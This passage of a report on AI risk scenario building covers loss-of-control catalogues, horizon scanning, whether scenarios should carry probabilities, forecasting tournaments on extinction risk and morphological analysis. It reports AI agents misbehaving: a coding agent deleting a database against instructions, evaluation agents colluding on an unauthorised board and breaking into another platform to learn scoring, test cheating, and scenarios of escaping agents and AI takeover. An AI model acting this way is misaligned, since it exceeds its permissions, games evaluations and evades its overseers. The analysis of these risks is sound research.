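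| Outcome | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 |
| Large-scale war | 1 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 1 |
| Manipulation of people | 1 |

Stix and colleagues divide failures of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually stop it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They set the upper limit for a deviation at a cost of about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded and four are strict. The cheapest would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold.

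They conclude that the term "loss of control" should not cover small failures, such as a recent case where a coding agent deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. That is sensible for a definition, but the catalogue has no concrete scenario between everyday mishaps and disasters costing tens of billions, which may be a gap for a horizon scan.

The method may have produced part of this pattern. Stix and colleagues counted a scenario as concrete only if they could put a price on it, and they acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price. They left out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome is too uncertain. They also used the same cost estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. Their chart of these two measures therefore plots the same quantity twice, and it cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting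 one of equal cost.

### How to tell whether a scan was good

A good scan should cover most of the dangers that later appear, but nobody can count what a panel has missed. Running two panels separately gives a rough estimate. Suppose one lists 20 dangers, the other lists 25, and five are on both lists. The second panel found a quarter of the first panel's dangers, so its 25 may be a quarter of all the dangers such panels could find, or about 100 in total. The real number is probably higher, because experts read much of the same material and their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The two bioengineering scans differed substantially, even though half of the 2020 panel had also taken part in 2017. Some of the difference came from a broader definition of the field and from new research, but probably neither list was close to complete.

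Ten years after their first horizon scan, the conservation researchers reviewed its 15 issues. They found that five had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one a low effect, while three had not emerged. This result is less convincing because the researchers were grading their own list. Scans can also misjudge timing. Participants in the 2017 bioengineering scan expected vaccine platforms that could be adapted to new pandemics to matter most after more than ten years, but by 2020 many of the candidate vaccines for COVID-19 used such platforms.

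Hindsight makes vague predictions look better than they were. To guard against this, organisers can finalise the list in advance, write down what would count as a match, and have people who did not take part judge the results. They can also track the issues that the panel rejected. If those come true as often as the issues on the final list, the scoring and discussion did not improve the selection. Kemp and colleagues published their score sheets, so anyone could run this check on their 83 issues.

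False alarms are harder to interpret. An issue with a one-in-ten chance of happening will usually come to nothing, even if the panel was right to list it. A danger that people prevented because of the scan will also look like a false alarm.

An incident from July 2026 allows a small test. Hundreds of AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's platform. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

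RAND's 2025 scenario of spreading agents matches the break-in under a loose rule, because both involve AI agents attacking other people's systems outside their operators' control. It doesn't match under a stricter rule that includes scale and motive, because RAND described a national emergency and gave the agents no known motive. Apollo's catalogue would class the break-in as a deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion, and it has no concrete scenario of that kind. Other published stories may have come closer. The choice of rule matters in practice because RAND's scenario would lead a government to prepare for a national cyberattack, while a story with the right motive would have led the company to secure its own tests.

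Both elements of the incident were already in print. Stix and colleagues mention AI systems that cheat to get higher test scores, though only as an example of today's minor failures, and RAND had written about agents that hack. People scanning for dangers could have combined the two, and one systematic way to do so is morphological analysis, which lists every combination of parameter values. But the right pair is easy to pick after the event. Beforehand, a panel with forty such elements would have 780 pairs to consider, which would take 130 hours at ten minutes each.

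## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A panel that cannot discuss all 780 pairs has to choose some of them, partly by how likely each one seems. Scenario makers have argued for half a century about whether to state that judgement as a number. Some refuse on principle, and others consider a scenario unfinished without a probability. Some would give probabilities only where a decision depends on them, and others only for events inside a scenario.

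### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. A scenario is plausible if a reader finds each step believable, given the steps before it. The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive futures must add up to 1, but plausibility has no such limit, so all eight of RAND's futures for a world with AGI can be plausible at once.

People confuse plausibility with probability partly because adding detail to a story can make it more plausible but less probable. Suppose the ministry puts the chance that an AI agent escapes and spreads before 2030 at 5 per cent. A writer then turns this into a story in which the agent rents servers (which would happen in 40 per cent of such escapes), pays with stolen card numbers (30 per cent of those cases) and is traced by investigators within a week (25 per cent of those). The probability of the whole story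 is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.15 per cent, about a thirtieth of the original figure. The story is easier to believe because it shows how an escape could happen, but each detail excludes the escapes that happen differently.

Anyone who gives such a scenario a probability has to say which class of futures it stands for, as with the insurers' bomb in Atlanta. Here the class could be all futures in which the agent escapes (5 per cent) or only those in which it escapes and rents servers (2 per cent).

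Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a six-sided die to distinguish probability, "belief" and "plausibility". In the example, you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one face in six is known to have a star, so the belief is 1/6. Only two faces are known to be blank, so the plausibility is 4/6. Plausibility in this technical sense measures what the evidence has not ruled out, which is closer to the everyday meaning of "possible". The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance and would close if you saw the other three faces.

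### The Shell tradition and its critics

Kahn did not assign probabilities to his nuclear scenarios because he meant them as hypothetical. Wack assigned none at Shell because numbers would have made the scenarios look like forecasts, which he wanted managers to stop relying on. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how leaving out probabilities became the standard teaching. Ian Wilson, a planner at General Electric, did attach intuitive probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market, but he gave up the practice after joining a consulting group that worked closely with Shell's planners. Peter Schwartz, an analyst from the same group, then wrote the book that most practitioners learned from.

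Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios give four reasons. Managers who see probabilities will plan for the most likely future, even though an unlikely one may hold the greatest threat or opportunity. Probabilities imply more precision than anyone has. Forecasts extend trends, so they miss sudden breaks. Finally, teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely agree on its odds, so asking for odds destroys the agreement that makes them act together.

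The last premise is the most persuasive for a small group working on its own problem. Parson, who criticises climate scenarios for lacking probabilities, accepts that probabilities are hard to calculate for complex narratives and that people who helped write the scenarios probably don't need them. The first premise is weaker. Practitioners often tell managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely, but that itself assigns probabilities. Wack's team also used odds when odds were helpful, as in the scenario that required three miracles.

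Millett adds that managers do not treat scenarios equally in practice. They drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishes. Having to state a probability makes managers consider likely futures they dislike and explain their reasoning to colleagues, who can challenge it.

Millett worked at Battelle, a research institute that calculated probabilities with a method called cross-impact analysis. Experts list up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes, and give each outcome a starting probability. They then judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other one. With three outcomes each, 24 factors have about 282 billion combinations, so a program adjusts the probabilities until each outcome has either happened or not, and counts how often each combination appears. The most frequent combinations count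 as the most likely scenarios.

These frequencies are only as good as the experts' inputs. Millett's evidence is experience from more than 100 projects, with no record of how often the most likely scenarios came true. He answers the question in his title with "Yes, when...", and his conditions are enough time and money, a team that understands probability, and managers who trust numbers. These conditions all concern the organisation, and they don't cover whether there is any evidence from which to estimate the probabilities, which is the main difficulty with advanced AI.

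### Forty emissions scenarios

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) brought the dispute to a much larger audience. It presented 40 scenarios for the twenty-first century, produced with six computer models. It argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them, and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001, and his side's argument has three premises. The first is that a risk consists of an impact and a probability. *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, a presentation by the scenario modellers Van Vuuren and Riahi that sets out both camps, gives the example of an asteroid that could destroy the Earth, news that nobody can judge properly without knowing that the chance is, say, one in a billion. The second premise is that decision-makers will use some probability whether or not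 the experts supply one. An engineer designing a sea wall may count scenarios and, if the sea rises above the wall in 10 of the 40, put the chance at 25 per cent. Had the modellers run more versions of the high-emissions story, the figure would have been higher, much as splitting one column of the ministry's table changed its best option. The third premise is that experts would guess better than the engineer.

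Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the IPCC's report, replied in the same journal a few weeks later. Van Vuuren and Riahi quote the main argument against probabilities, that assigning them in a state of ignorance replaces real uncertainty with "spuriously constructed expert opinion". Researchers can use past records to estimate how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, because the climate will keep obeying the same physical laws. But emissions depend on people's values, behaviour and politics, which may not follow past patterns.

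Scenario probabilities also depend on choices that the scenarios are meant to inform. A government deciding whether to cut emissions gains nothing from an estimate of the probability that it will do so. Risbey (2004), in *Agency and the Assignment of Probabilities to Greenhouse Emissions Scenarios*, discusses this difficulty. It is a strong argument against assigning probabilities for governments but a weak one for everybody else. An engineer, for example, has no control over world climate policy and can treat it as another uncertain fact. Parson notes that such users may want scenarios that already include the cuts governments are likely to make, while the people who decide on the cuts need a wider range. The same set of scenarios can therefore need probabilities for some readers and not for others.

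Schneider's final premise is also open to doubt. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, 2004) point out that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty. For example, an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, based on temperatures since 1856, had a much wider spread than the IPCC's range. They add that decision makers tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their existing values. An official number might therefore not replace the politically motivated guesses that worried Schneider's side.

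### Probabilities only where the choice needs them

Notably, Nakicenovic co-wrote that paper, which does not reject probabilities. It argues against the usual practice of assigning them first and recommends robust decision making, which assigns them last and only where the choice depends on them. In one study that Lempert and colleagues describe, the choice of near-term climate policy depended on two of the uncertainties examined, the chance of drastic damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. The ministry's one-third threshold for strict limits works in the same way.

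The argument assumes that most uncertain quantities do not affect the choice, and that people who could never agree on dozens of probabilities may agree on one or two. It also distinguishes two uses of probability. "A strong climate response is less likely than a moderate one" is a claim about the world, with one correct answer. "The first policy is better for anyone who puts more than a third of the weight on these futures" only organises information, and people with different beliefs can all accept it. Readers tend to mistake the second kind of statement for the first, so the analyst has to distinguish them clearly.

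Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach is in some ways more subjective, since the analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to test. They prefer the older approach when science can set firm limits on a problem or when there are few ways to hedge.

Their approach also requires knowing what decision is to be made. The ministry does, so it can work out which probabilities matter. People who write scenarios for publication do not know who will read them, and a few probabilities chosen for one group of readers would be of little use to the rest.

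### Probabilities inside a storyline

Conditional probabilities avoid part of the dispute. Van Vuuren and Riahi hesitate to say how likely a strict climate policy is, but they find it much easier to say what would follow from one. Their method uses a story to fix the factors that are hard to assign probabilities to, such as politics. Modellers then select the most important of the other inputs, estimate a central value and a range for each that fit the story, and run the model with 500 random combinations of values.

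One study estimated a range of emissions for each of four IPCC storylines. Within each storyline, 90 per cent of the results fell within a spread of about 40 per cent around the central value, and three of the four ranges overlapped strongly. Very different societies could therefore produce similar emissions, which would have been hidden if each scenario had been drawn as a single line, as is usual.

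The ministry could use the same method for the spreading agent. Suppose forecasters put the yearly chance of an outbreak at 2 per cent if governments impose binding security rules on model weights, and at 12 per cent if they do not. If r is the probability of the rules, the overall chance is

2r + 12(1 − r) per cent

which lies between 2 and 12 whatever anyone thinks of the diplomacy. An official who can help to bring the rules about does not need r at all.

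The two figures are easy to misread, though. In both of the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenarios, a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs. Someone who looked only at futures with such a slowdown would find many incidents, because the incidents caused the slowdown. Similarly, if governments imposed security rules only after an outbreak, a forecaster asked about "worlds with rules" would give a high probability of an outbreak. The ministry has to ask what would happen if it imposed the rules, rather than what it should expect on learning that rules exist.

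The method also assigns no probabilities to the storylines themselves, and these probabilities can matter most. Van Vuuren and Riahi present a study in which delay in political action affected the chance of keeping global warming below 2°C more than climate physics, energy demand or available technology did. Political action is also the factor to which they were least willing to assign a probability.

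### How the highest pathway became the expected one

Climate researchers later replaced the scenarios of 2000 with four standard pathways, named after the extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. The highest was RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and Riahi place it at the high end of more than 500 scenarios published over five years, and describe it as a world of 12 billion people that returns to coal.

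The high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 was published without a probability, and many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it were the future to expect without new policies. In a 2020 *Nature* article, climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged their colleagues to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still gave no general likelihoods for its scenarios, but it said that emissions this high had become unlikely, given recent changes in energy supply.

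Parson had described the opposite error in 2008. Scenario teams would not say whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of their range than at the ends, or how likely they were to fall outside it, and called the scenarios "all plausible" or "equally sound". They tended to leave out extreme cases because they had no way to mark them as unlikely, and including them might make them look likely. An IPCC assessment excluded the loss of a major ice sheet from its scenarios of sea-level rise, and no public set examined a failure of development in poor countries.

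When scenarios carry no likelihoods, their makers may therefore make the set too mild for fear of being misread, or readers may mistake an extreme case for a normal one. A rough label would have reduced both problems without giving an exact probability, for example "We think emissions this high are unlikely, and include them to test defences". Readers would then have known the makers' view, though they might still have ignored it, since a worst case makes a better headline.

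### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

Individual estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tested whether discussion could narrow such gaps. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

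| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, and few people changed their minds. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so the disagreement was partly about how dangerous the world is in general.

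In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider why four months of argument did so little to bring participants' forecasts closer together. Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence should have converged, but ordinary people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they have less reason to stop when nobody will check the answer for decades. The participants most worried about AI fitted this account, since their forecasts were extreme only for distant dates and they overestimated how worried other people were.

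The make-up of the groups may also have mattered. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually concerned. Some participants also blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply.

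A smaller follow-up in 2023 removed some of these obstacles. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Over the next thousand years, however, the worried group gave a 40 per cent probability to AI doing humanity severe harm of some kind, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and whether it would amount to extinction or collapse. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

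Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Reading about the dangers may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about them, and a survey cannot separate these effects.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 short-term questions out of the tournament's 172 had known answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI reached on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical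 Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent.

These results do not show that the experts are right about extinction. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, where both groups were far too optimistic. A general expectation of rapid technical change would explain both results. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

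How a question is asked can affect estimates even more than the choice of forecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median estimate of extinction risk of 5 per cent when asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities. Experts with settled views would probably vary less, but the institute had not tested them this way.

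The two groups in the tournament agreed on much of what to do, despite the gap between their median forecasts. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Several sceptics in the follow-up said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high. This supports Lempert and colleagues' approach, because the possible loss is so large that modest precautions are justified at either group's median probability. The gap would matter for a costly measure such as a cap on computing power.

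Lohn argues that some of the disagreement comes from using one number to express both how likely a catastrophe is and how much is known about it. Lohn instead divides 100 per cent among certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An estimate of 25 per cent could then mean 25, 75 and 0 from someone who thinks the evidence is complete, or 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 from someone who thinks almost nothing is known. Both give 25 per cent because the first two numbers are in the ratio 1 to 3.

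An analyst can also discount an estimate according to the expert's reliability, which is only 30 per cent in one of Lohn's examples. Assuming that each group in the tournament claimed no ignorance of its own, that discount turns the experts' 3 per cent into 0.9 per cent for extinction, 29.1 against and 70 of ignorance. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent becomes 0.1, 29.9 and 70. The groups now look nearly alike, mostly because of the 30 per cent figure, which nobody measured. A ministry whose threshold is 2 per cent also learns little from a range from under 1 per cent to about 70. Lohn's questions about the strength of the evidence on each side are still worth asking, because the answers show whether more research could change the estimate.

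### Scenario sets with and without forecasts

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the choices that lead there rather than about which future was most probable. This is Shell's argument, and it has some force for readers who would otherwise skip the scenarios marked unlikely.

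Judgements of probability still entered the work. The Centre's team discarded combinations it found implausible, such as an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. It also left out the combination of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, and effective safeguards against large-scale misuse. The team explained that this combination was less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. A reader who sees only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

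The appendix also gives some evidence of likelihood. The fastest scenario, "Take-off", assumed that at the end of 2025 AI would score 1.21 on RE-Bench, a test of AI's ability to do AI research on which a strong reference solution scores 1. This was the same as the median forecast on Metaculus. A match on one benchmark in the first year does not make the rest of the scenario likely, but policymakers would probably have wanted to know about it.

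The AI Futures Project published forecasts alongside *AI 2027*. Critics could then challenge the forecasts separately from the story, and the project could revise its dates without rewriting the story. The disadvantage is that readers remember the year in the title even after the project revises its dates. A median forecast, even if correct, only gives the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, and the full story, with its particular companies, politicians and decisions, is much less likely than that.

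*The Economics of p(doom)* attaches numbers to its stories. For "Nothing Ever Changes", it combines inputs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 into a risk of 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median. "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI" comes to 0.01 per cent or less and represents LeCun's view. The paper describes the inputs as rough guesses, loosely linked to what the experts have said. Many other sets of inputs would also give 0.38 per cent, so the table shows what someone might believe in order to hold a view, but it provides no evidence for that view.

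For scenarios aimed at the general public, the best compromise is probably to give each one a rough label, such as "close to our median" or "an unlikely extreme", and add conditional forecasts for a few events within it. The Centre's reasons count against precise figures much more than against such labels.

### Estimating each step of a finished story

Engineers in dangerous industries write the scenario first and then estimate its parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to do the same. They define a risk model as a causal path from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of the likelihood and severity of each step. Publicly available work on AI usually covers only part of this. A test may show that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they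 target and whether the defences work.

Modellers can trace the path to harm forwards or backwards. An event tree starts with one event, such as the release of a model that can run sophisticated email scams, and branches on questions such as whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether it reaches critical infrastructure. A fault tree starts from the final harm and works back to the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. Experts then estimate the probability of each branch, usually as a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a spread of results. Modellers can later update the estimates with new test results and incidents. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to have underwriters price finished stories relies on a similar division of labour.

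Touzet and colleagues give four reasons for using numbers where possible. Decision makers can compare scenarios and weigh risks against benefits. They can also see at which step AI adds the most risk, and so where to put a safeguard. Analysts can check estimates against incidents and experiments. They can also state a margin of error for each number. The second reason holds even if the overall estimate is poor, since one step can still stand out as the best place to intervene.

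The method does not remove the disagreement seen in the tournament, because experts would supply most of the estimates, but it might show where they disagree. In the 2023 follow-up, two of the main points of dispute were whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced AI and how well society would respond. A step-by-step model would have a separate branch for each, whereas a single figure for extinction combines them.

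Multiplying the branches together is where modellers can go most badly wrong. The spreading agent has to complete four steps, from finding a flaw in its network to outpacing the defenders. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that agents will be highly skilled, in which case each step succeeds with a probability of 0.8. Otherwise each succeeds with a probability of 0.1. An expert asked about any one step would correctly answer 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Multiplying four such answers gives 0.17⁴, or about 0.08 per cent. The true figure is

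0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.041

or 4.1 per cent, about 49 times higher, because an agent that completes one step is probably skilled enough to complete the others. Asking experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded avoids the error, provided they really do take the earlier successes into account.

Attempts can also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers whose first hundred fraudulent emails fail. A simple model treats the next email as another independent try with the same odds, but the attackers have learned from their failures, so the model underestimates the chance that an email eventually gets through.

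They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. The nuclear and aviation industries, among others, combine probabilities with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, with developers building the risk models, independent experts auditing them and regulators comparing the results with a limit fixed in advance. Guaranteeing that an AI system meets firm requirements is harder than estimating probabilities, because training produces systems that even their developers only partly understand. Until someone can give such guarantees, regulators would rely mainly on estimates like the 0.08 and 4.1 per cent above, and would need to see the assumptions about skill behind each one.

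## Building scenarios for capabilities that do not yet exist

Experts can estimate the steps in a scenario only after someone has written it. For most subjects, the writer can draw on the past. A designer inventing a tank battle can look up the range of a tank's gun, but someone writing about an AI system that outperforms human researchers has to decide what the system can do, how anybody would notice, and how governments would respond. Most teams cross two uncertainties to get four futures, combine many parameters and discard the combinations that make no sense, or write a single narrative one period at a time. Others choose a future they want and work backwards from it.

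### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest method produces a two-by-two grid. A team chooses the decision it wants to inform and a target year. It lists the forces that could affect the decision and sets aside those it can predict fairly well, such as population ageing. From the rest, it picks the two that matter most and are hardest to predict. It gives each of these two opposite values, which produces four combinations, and writes a story for each one explaining how the world got there from the present.

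Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* how Unum, a company that sells income protection and other employee benefits in Britain, arrived at two such uncertainties in early 2025. The strategy team began by writing down its "ghost scenario", the future that senior managers were already assuming without saying so. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposite claims, for example that AI would create highly skilled jobs or displace workers on a large scale. Each group worked out a chain of events leading to its outcomes by 2040, and overlapping chains were merged. The two remaining uncertainties were whether AI would mainly create or displace jobs, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. Unum finished with four futures: the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

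The main advantage of a two-by-two grid is that managers can keep its four futures in mind and argue about them. Its drawback is that it hides every uncertainty that isn't on its axes. The Centre for Future Generations chose nine core parameters for its AI scenarios, which form 36 possible pairs. A team using a grid would have to choose one pair and let the other seven parameters vary unnoticed.

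The cells can also differ greatly in probability if the two uncertainties influence each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to create or to displace jobs, and the government intervenes strongly in 80 per cent of the futures where it displaces them and in 20 per cent of the others. Two cells then have a probability of 40 per cent each and the other two 10 per cent each, although all four are drawn the same size.

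### Nine parameters, 512 combinations

Morphological analysis can handle more parameters. A team defines each parameter, lists its possible values, writes out every combination, and removes those that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It then groups the rest into a few scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations used this method for the scenarios it published in 2025. It reports starting from 25 candidate parameters, though its published lists contain 22. It removed those that were mainly causes ("upstream") or consequences ("downstream") of other parameters, and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question.

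| Parameter | Meaning of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps, of a kind common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge their work |
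| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other, for example by investing over $10 billion |
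| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on the most advanced AI |

Nine yes-or-no answers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Instead of reading through them all, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers it could rule out, and published four exclusions.

| Excluded combination, as listed | The team's reason |
|---|---|
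| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | AI is less capable in such futures, so alignment matters less |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | The two kinds of lead cannot occur together unless countries coordinate development |
| Powerful open models, no guardrails | Futures in which people misuse open models are more relevant to policy |
| US–China rivalry, no automated AI research | Governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the gains from automated research |

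The Centre doesn't say how many combinations survive, but the number follows from the exclusions. They affect three separate groups of parameters:

- Open models and guardrails have four combinations. One exclusion applies, which leaves 3.
- Front-runner, US lead and safety agreement have eight combinations. One exclusion applies, which leaves 7.
- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. If AI research is automated, all four combinations of the other two survive. If it is not, only the combination with alignment and without rivalry survives. That leaves 5.

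No exclusion mentions useful agents, which can take either value. The total is therefore 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210.

Listing the exclusions as pairings lets outsiders check them, and some contain mistakes. The team says it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, but the pairing it lists removes the opposite case, open models with no effective guardrails. Either way, 210 combinations remain, and 70 of them include powerful open models. Guardrails work in all 70 if the pairing is correct and fail in all 70 if the explanation is. The explanation is probably what the team meant, because in one of the published endings a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model and hackers exploit it.

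The exclusion about leads has a similar problem. A narrow US lead means less than a year in the list of parameters, but at least a year in the explanation of the exclusion. Under the listed definition, the excluded combination is possible if the front-runner is Chinese, since an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The exclusion therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year and no safety agreement exists, and many governments would want to consider those futures.

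The exclusions also tilt the set towards rapid progress. Half of the original 512 combinations had no automated AI research, but only 42 of the remaining 210, or one in five, lack it. These proportions aren't probabilities, but they affect how much variety the team sees when it starts grouping the combinations.

### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

The team did the rest by judgement, aiming for about ten narratives, each representing about 21 surviving combinations on average. It started with futures it thought the set had to include, such as a contest between the United States and China in which AI research is automated, the American lead is slim and no treaty exists. It then asked whether changing another parameter, such as scalable alignment, would alter the decisions policymakers face, and merged the variants if it would not. The Centre acknowledges that this lost some nuance.

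Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense stand-off more likely, so the published scenario includes both endings. The final set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

Two factors that the team had removed as upstream reappear as causes in the scenarios. A shortage of good training data drives the Plateau, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan disrupts the chip supply in one ending of Arms Race. The list of combinations was therefore mainly a check that the writers had considered a wide range of futures. Another team could start with the same 210 combinations and end up with five different scenarios, and the Centre does not claim that its approach is replicable.

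To help readers, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how few organisations control the most advanced systems. It describes the axes as imprecise and the positions as approximate. The result resembles a two-by-two grid, but the team chose the axes after writing the scenarios and did not have to fill every corner.

The British government's scenarios handle many parameters more loosely. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* built its first set on five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important and uncertain. Each is a group of open questions rather than a yes-or-no statement. Capability, for instance, covers what AI systems can achieve, whether they can act in the physical world and how quickly they improve. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set with five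 scenarios built on six uncertainties, including capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The new scenarios are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

Open questions can describe differences of degree that a yes-or-no parameter misses, such as a two-year American lead versus a thirteen-month one. But nobody can count the combinations or see exactly which ones the writers excluded. The British set's six uncertainties would give 64 combinations if each had only two values, and 729 if each had three. Its five scenarios therefore leave out most of the possible futures too.

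### One story, written period by period

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows one course of events in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals the company's model, and within about a year AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task. The AI develops its own goals, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to continue. In one ending the committee races on and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other the committee slows development and humans survive.

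The writers started with the period up to mid-2025 and worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They did not aim for a particular one. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

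They gave several reasons for choosing this form. Claims about the future are often vague, and other people who warned of an AI takeover had rarely worked through how it would unfold. Writing out the whole sequence makes the authors notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions let readers judge years later who was right, and a story reaches more people than an abstract argument. They also cited a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, which foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is a single example chosen by a team that includes its author, so it shows that the form can work but not how often it does.

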